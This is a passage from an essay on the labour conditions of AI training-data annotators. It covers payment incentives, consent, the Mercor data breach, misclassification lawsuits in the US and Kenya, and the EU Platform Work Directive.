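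Pay by the task gives annotators an obvious reason to rush. Suppose each comparison pays 50 cents. A careful annotator spends three minutes on it and is wrong 15% of the time, while a hurried one spends one minute and is wrong 30% of the time. They earn $10 and $30 an hour. If the developer deducts $d$ dollars for every mistake, careful work pays better only when

$$10-3d>30-18d,$$

which requires a deduction of more than $1.33. If the developer can check only one answer in ten, the deduction has to exceed $13.33, about 27 times the payment for a comparison. Few people would accept such terms, especially for questions with no agreed answer.

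Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush, but then an annotator can earn more by working slowly. Estimated task times and monitoring software are two ways to prevent that, though estimates that are too short recreate the pressure to rush.

Experiments on payment give mixed results. In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that higher pay led online workers to complete more tasks, but not to do them better. The form of payment mattered more. On word puzzles, paying per finished puzzle instead of per word produced better work for less money. In 2015, Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues found that bonuses for accuracy helped only on tasks where extra effort could improve the answer, and only if the bonus was large enough to notice. That may be why the 75-pence bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment had no clear effect. These findings don't justify low pay, since a wage can be unfair even if raising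 it doesn't improve accuracy.

There is better evidence that instructions matter. In *Safe RLHF*, for example, annotators agreed more when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. When a question is vague, annotators have to decide for themselves what it means. In Katya's second project, she judged a chatbot's tone in conversations with users in Malaysia and Vietnam, many of whom seemed to be practising English. Whether the chatbot should correct every mistake depends on whether the client was building a language tutor or a general assistant, which annotators may not know.

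Ending projects abruptly may also waste skill. In Jain and colleagues' study, unassisted raters did better in a later round, when many had practised, so a company that keeps replacing its annotators will probably lose some of any skill they have gained.

Working conditions could also make errors more systematic. If everyone has two minutes for a ten-minute task, many may use the same shortcut, such as choosing the longer or more confident reply. Nobody seems to have tested this in a real annotation project. A developer could test it fairly cheaply by giving randomly chosen annotators twice as long and comparing their answers with those of the other annotators on items that experts had already checked.

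### Consent and replacement

Consent usually requires a person to know what they are agreeing to and to have a reasonable alternative, and it is more meaningful when they can afford to decline. Katya agreed to a background check and monitoring without knowing the client, when she urgently needed money and a place to live. The science writer John Horgan was in a different position when Mercor sent him an invitation in November 2026. He publicly discusses the offer as a moral dilemma in *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026).

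Annotators may also handle other people's data. Katya read the chats of real users who were learning English and may not have expected a stranger to grade their conversations.

In the US survey, 52% of annotators believed their work would help AI replace other people's jobs, and 36% expected it to replace their own. Katya said she had lost her work because of ChatGPT and was now being asked to train a model to do that work in the worst way imaginable. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, one reporter who worked for Meta compared AI to a car and humans to its fuel.

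Refusing the work has little effect unless others refuse too. If a developer needs 50 lawyers and 5,000 are qualified, a lawyer who turns down ten hours at $400 an hour loses $4,000, and the developer hires someone else. Each lawyer may therefore accept even if all 5,000 would prefer that nobody did. This is a reason for professional bodies or unions to negotiate collectively. They could seek royalties, for instance, since a rubric that takes an expert a few hours to write can be used to score answers for years. Contractors now usually receive a single payment for their time.

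Foody argues the opposite, that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable, because every job will need its own AI agents. Mercor's revenue fits this so far. But growing demand for experts overall wouldn't protect any particular profession, since Mercor can move on once models have learned it. Longreads summarises Dzieza's feature as describing this pattern, in which companies extract knowledge from law, science or writing before turning to the next field.

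The work can still be the best option available. A woman with an Ivy League doctorate, whom Futurism calls Jen, was living on food stamps when she applied to Mercor for a job at $55 an hour, far more than she had earned as a cashier and substitute teacher. Stopping such work because it is exploitative would leave her worse off unless something better replaced it. Her lack of alternatives also lets a company offer the work without job security.

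### The Mercor breach

In late March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a software package that Mercor used. The attack may have exposed up to four terabytes of internal data, including contractors' personal information. Several groups of people filed class-action lawsuits in response.

Contractors had little choice about handing over their data. Applicants like Katya had to appear on camera and pass a background check before they could earn anything, so the breach could also affect people who never got work. People whose data leaks can't change their face or voice as they would a password.

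Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the attack and had not resumed it by 22 July, according to 茄子, who cites Wired. The headline of *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) makes the stronger claim that Mercor lost Meta as a customer because of the breach. A pause protects the client from further leaks, but contractors on its projects can lose their income because of a security failure they didn't cause. Mercor recovered quickly, doubling its valuation from $10 billion to $20 billion by November.

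### Lawsuits in the United States and Kenya

The main legal question in the United States is whether annotators are independent contractors or employees. Employees have a right to the minimum wage and, in many cases, to overtime and pay for time spent waiting or training. At $15 an hour, eight unpaid hours of waiting a week amount to $6,240 a year.

To classify a worker as a contractor under California's demanding test, a company must show, among other things, that the worker is free from its control and does work outside its usual business. Monitoring software is evidence of control, and producing training data looks like the usual business of a company that sells it. A company such as Mercor may answer that it runs a marketplace and that contractors choose their own hours.

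Contractors sued Scale AI, another large supplier of training data, in December 2024 and January 2025, alleging that it had misclassified and underpaid them. One suit also alleged psychological harm from disturbing material. A misclassification suit against Surge AI followed in May 2025. Moneywise also reports open cases about the status of AI trainers, including one in which the plaintiffs allege a "scheme to misclassify workers". These are allegations, and a settlement would not decide whether other workers are misclassified.

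The leading cases in Kenya concern content moderators. Daniel Motaung sued Meta and Sama in 2022 over pay and trauma, and more than 180 other moderators sued in 2023 after losing their jobs. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was a foreign company that did not employ the moderators. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed the cases to proceed against Meta, without deciding whether it had done anything wrong. The ruling matters to annotators because many of them also work for a local contractor on behalf of a foreign developer, and could use the same argument to sue the developer.

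### The European Union's Platform Work Directive

EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. It applies to companies that organise paid work through a website or app and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. The work can be entirely online, so annotation qualifies.

If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Other rules also protect people who are genuinely self-employed. A platform may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or collect data while they aren't working or offering to work. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. Platforms must also give workers a way to contact each other privately, which would help annotators who now know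 their colleagues only through a company's chat channel.

Coverage depends on where the annotator works, not where the platform or its client is based:

| Annotator | Does the directive apply? |
|---|---|
| A freelancer in Poland who gets tasks from a US platform that rates workers automatically | Yes |
| The same freelancer, hired through a subcontractor of the platform | Yes, with equivalent protection |
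| An employee in a Dublin office whose human manager assigns all the work | Probably not, but ordinary employment law applies |
| An annotator in Nairobi who labels data for a French company | No |
| A contractor in California | No |
| A ChatGPT user in Spain who clicks a thumbs-down | No, because it isn't paid work |

The directive therefore does not cover the Kenyan annotators with the lowest reported pay or anyone in the US survey. For the annotators it does cover, the outcome depends largely on national courts, because each country uses its own definition of control. An annotator who picks projects freely but works under screen-recording software could be an employee in one member state and self-employed in another. The directive also does not require a client to continue a project. In Warsaw, Katya would have had stronger rights over her data, and possibly a claim to notice or severance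 pay if a court had found her to be an employee. The project could still have ended after two days.
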